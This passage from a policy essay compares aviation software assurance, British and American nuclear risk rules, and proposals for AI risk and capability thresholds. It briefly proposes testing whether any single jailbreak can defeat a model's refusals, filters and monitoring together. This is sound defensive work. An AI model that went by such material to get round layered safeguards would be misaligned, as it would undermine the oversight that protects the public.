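Aviation regulators require that each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They got this figure by dividing up a total limit, much as the AI limit was divided into shares earlier. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of that rate.

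Engineers can estimate such rates for pumps and wiring by combining the failure rates of parts. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails because of design mistakes that nobody has found yet. To show with 95 percent confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to test it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers 34 years.

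Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also rule out using separately written versions of a program as a shortcut to showing high reliability. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But experiments had found that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions are independent enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

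Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what a clean record should lead someone to believe. For a person who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another $s$ hours after $t$ hours without a failure is roughly

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. After four years without an AI catastrophe, the same formula gives an 80 percent chance of a fifth year without one. Nearly everyone would consider that far too pessimistic, but they would need reasons other than the four-year record. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that someone who has 1,000 hours of failure-free testing and believes the program will probably run for a million must have believed nearly the same thing before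 the tests began.

The US Federal Aviation Administration accepted this limit in its 1988 guidance on the rule, AC 25.1309-1A, which says that it isn't feasible to assess how many errors remain in software after development and testing. So regulators accept software based on the process its developers followed, not on a failure rate. The process must be stricter if a failure would be worse, and the current standard, DO-178C, has five levels of strictness.

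| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| None | E | 0 |

The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. At level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself. For example, if the software should act only when the aircraft is on the ground and the wheels are turning, testers must show that changing either condition alone changes what the software does. Some objectives require someone other than the author to do the checking.

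Barrett and colleagues describe this approach as an indirect way of supporting a probability, in which a developer follows a standard and takes the figure from it. That goes too far for aircraft software, because DO-178C warns engineers against treating a software level as a failure rate. Regulators have in effect decided that software built to that standard is good enough, without saying how often it will fail.

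The rule has a good record, but depends on someone judging the effect of a failure correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but Boeing had rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. MCAS activated this way in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

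AI developers can't simply adopt DO-178C, the aviation software standard, because neural networks aren't written line by line from requirements. Barrett and colleagues note that no comparable standard exists for frontier AI, so each developer decides how much assurance is enough. A regulator could list required tests and controls, but it would not have a record comparable to the decades of flights that showed whether aircraft standards worked.

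Aviation also requires that no single failure, however improbable, be enough to cause a catastrophe. This principle would be easier to apply to AI. A regulator could require that no single jailbreak defeat a model's refusals, filters and account monitoring together. Testers can switch off one safeguard and see whether the others hold. The test would catch a developer that relies on a single layer of protection, and it doesn't need anyone's estimate, though it wouldn't show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

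British nuclear law starts from the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner's death. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the cost and trouble of preventing it, and may refuse a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An operator therefore can't stop reducing risk just because its estimate falls below the upper limit, so it gains less from a low estimate.

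A developer still gains from underestimating its risk, because it then has to spend less on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of an event that kills 1,000 people, a regulator values each life at $10 million, and a cost is grossly disproportionate if it exceeds ten times the benefit. If the risk is 1 in 50,000 per year, the safeguard saves an average of 0.01 lives per year, and the developer must pay up to $1 million a year for it. If the risk is really 1 in 500, the developer must pay up to $100 million a year. A developer that underestimates its risk a hundredfold can therefore reject nearly every expensive safeguard and believe that it has done its duty.

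British inspectors reduce this problem by first asking whether the operator has followed established good practice. An operator can't simply cite a low risk estimate to justify leaving out something that other plants routinely do. AI companies have some common practices, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, but these are recent and largely defined by the companies themselves. Koessler and colleagues also report more general criticisms of the duty, including that it is vague and can hold back innovation.

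American nuclear regulators treat the risk estimate as one input among several. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose numerical limits came up earlier, an operator that wants to change a plant has to show that

- the change meets existing regulations,
- several layers of protection remain,
- there are still adequate safety margins,
- any increase in risk is small, and
- someone will monitor the effects.

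Only the fourth condition depends directly on the estimate. If the analysts have left out a possible accident, the layers of protection and safety margins may still prevent it. An operator with a very low risk estimate but only one layer of protection would not meet the conditions. The weakness of these conditions is that words like "adequate" leave much to the judgment of the regulator's staff, who need enough expertise to disagree with the operator.

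### Where the judgment goes under each AI proposal

All of these regulators still depend on judgment. Aviation regulators use it to rate failures, British regulators to identify good practice, and American regulators to assess margins. Critics can object that every proposal for AI depends on judgment too, so it is more useful to compare where each proposal uses judgment and whether anyone can check it.

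Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They would keep risk thresholds because these concern harm itself and put different dangers on one scale. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. They would not base decisions on risk thresholds alone, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. Tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain.

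The invented bioweapon chain shows how the recommendation would work. Without the 5 percent chance of producing a working weapon, the probabilities in the chain multiply to 4 in 10,000. The overall probability would therefore reach a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the chance of producing a weapon rose to 25 percent. The developer could set its capability threshold at the point where a model would give a group that 25 percent chance. To check whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer could test whether novices with the model's help can complete harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty.

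The objection is strong here. The threshold still depends on the panel's guesses, and if the true probability of each of the other four steps is twice the panel's estimate, the threshold should be about 1.6 percent instead of 25 percent. Once the company's policy says only that a model must not "substantially help a novice produce a biological weapon", readers can't see the numbers behind that rule.

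But using the panel's risk estimates to set a capability threshold has two advantages. The panel makes its judgment before anyone knows which model will be near the threshold, so there is less pressure to favor a particular release. Later decisions then depend on a test that an outsider can repeat. To keep these advantages, the developer has to publish how it derived the threshold and reconsider it when attackers or safeguards change. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too loose, if the benefits are large or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A regulator should make that decision, because the company has an interest in the outcome.

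The proposal would still let a risk estimate affect a release directly. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run another round of tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. But an estimate below the limit would not count as proof of safety.

SaferAI gives quantified risk a larger role. In the system that Touzet and colleagues outlined, the regulator compares the result of an audited risk model directly with the limit. Reviewers can see the judgments behind the result, challenge each step and recalculate the total. A risk model can also show whether a new safeguard makes up for a more capable model, which a capability threshold can't easily do. But the final comparison depends on the least reliable number in the process, and the developer's interest in that number could influence it. Murray and colleagues advise against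 using their exact figures for decisions, which is a good reason not to make such a comparison decisive yet. It is also a reason to have developers build the models now, because regulators need practice with them to learn how far to trust them.

Other proposals, including one by Wasil and colleagues, would put the burden of proof on the developer, withholding permission until it shows that the risk is acceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt the development of more capable systems. If an estimate can't show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a burden-of-proof rule, read strictly, would prohibit release. Such a rule deals with the incentive problem better than the alternatives if the regulator refuses weak evidence, because the developer then gains nothing from producing a low estimate.

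If a developer must show that risk is below the threshold, someone still has to decide what counts as showing it. If the standard is statistical proof, the developer needs about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the rule amounts to a permanent ban. If the standard is a convincing safety case, the regulator still has to judge arguments and experts, but refuses by default. A ban also has drawbacks that a risk threshold doesn't count, such as delayed medical research, and weighing them against a catastrophe of unknown probability takes another judgment.

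The rule also needs a limited scope, since few people would apply it to a spam filter. It might cover only models whose failure or misuse could kill thousands of people, which a regulator would probably identify through capability tests. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about software: if nobody can show that a program is reliable enough for a task, engineers can design the system to depend less on the program, for example by adding a simpler backup. For AI, that could mean letting a model answer questions about biology but not control laboratory equipment, or releasing it only to institutions that the developer has checked. The regulator would then have to judge whether those restrictions hold, which testers can at least check by trying to get around them.
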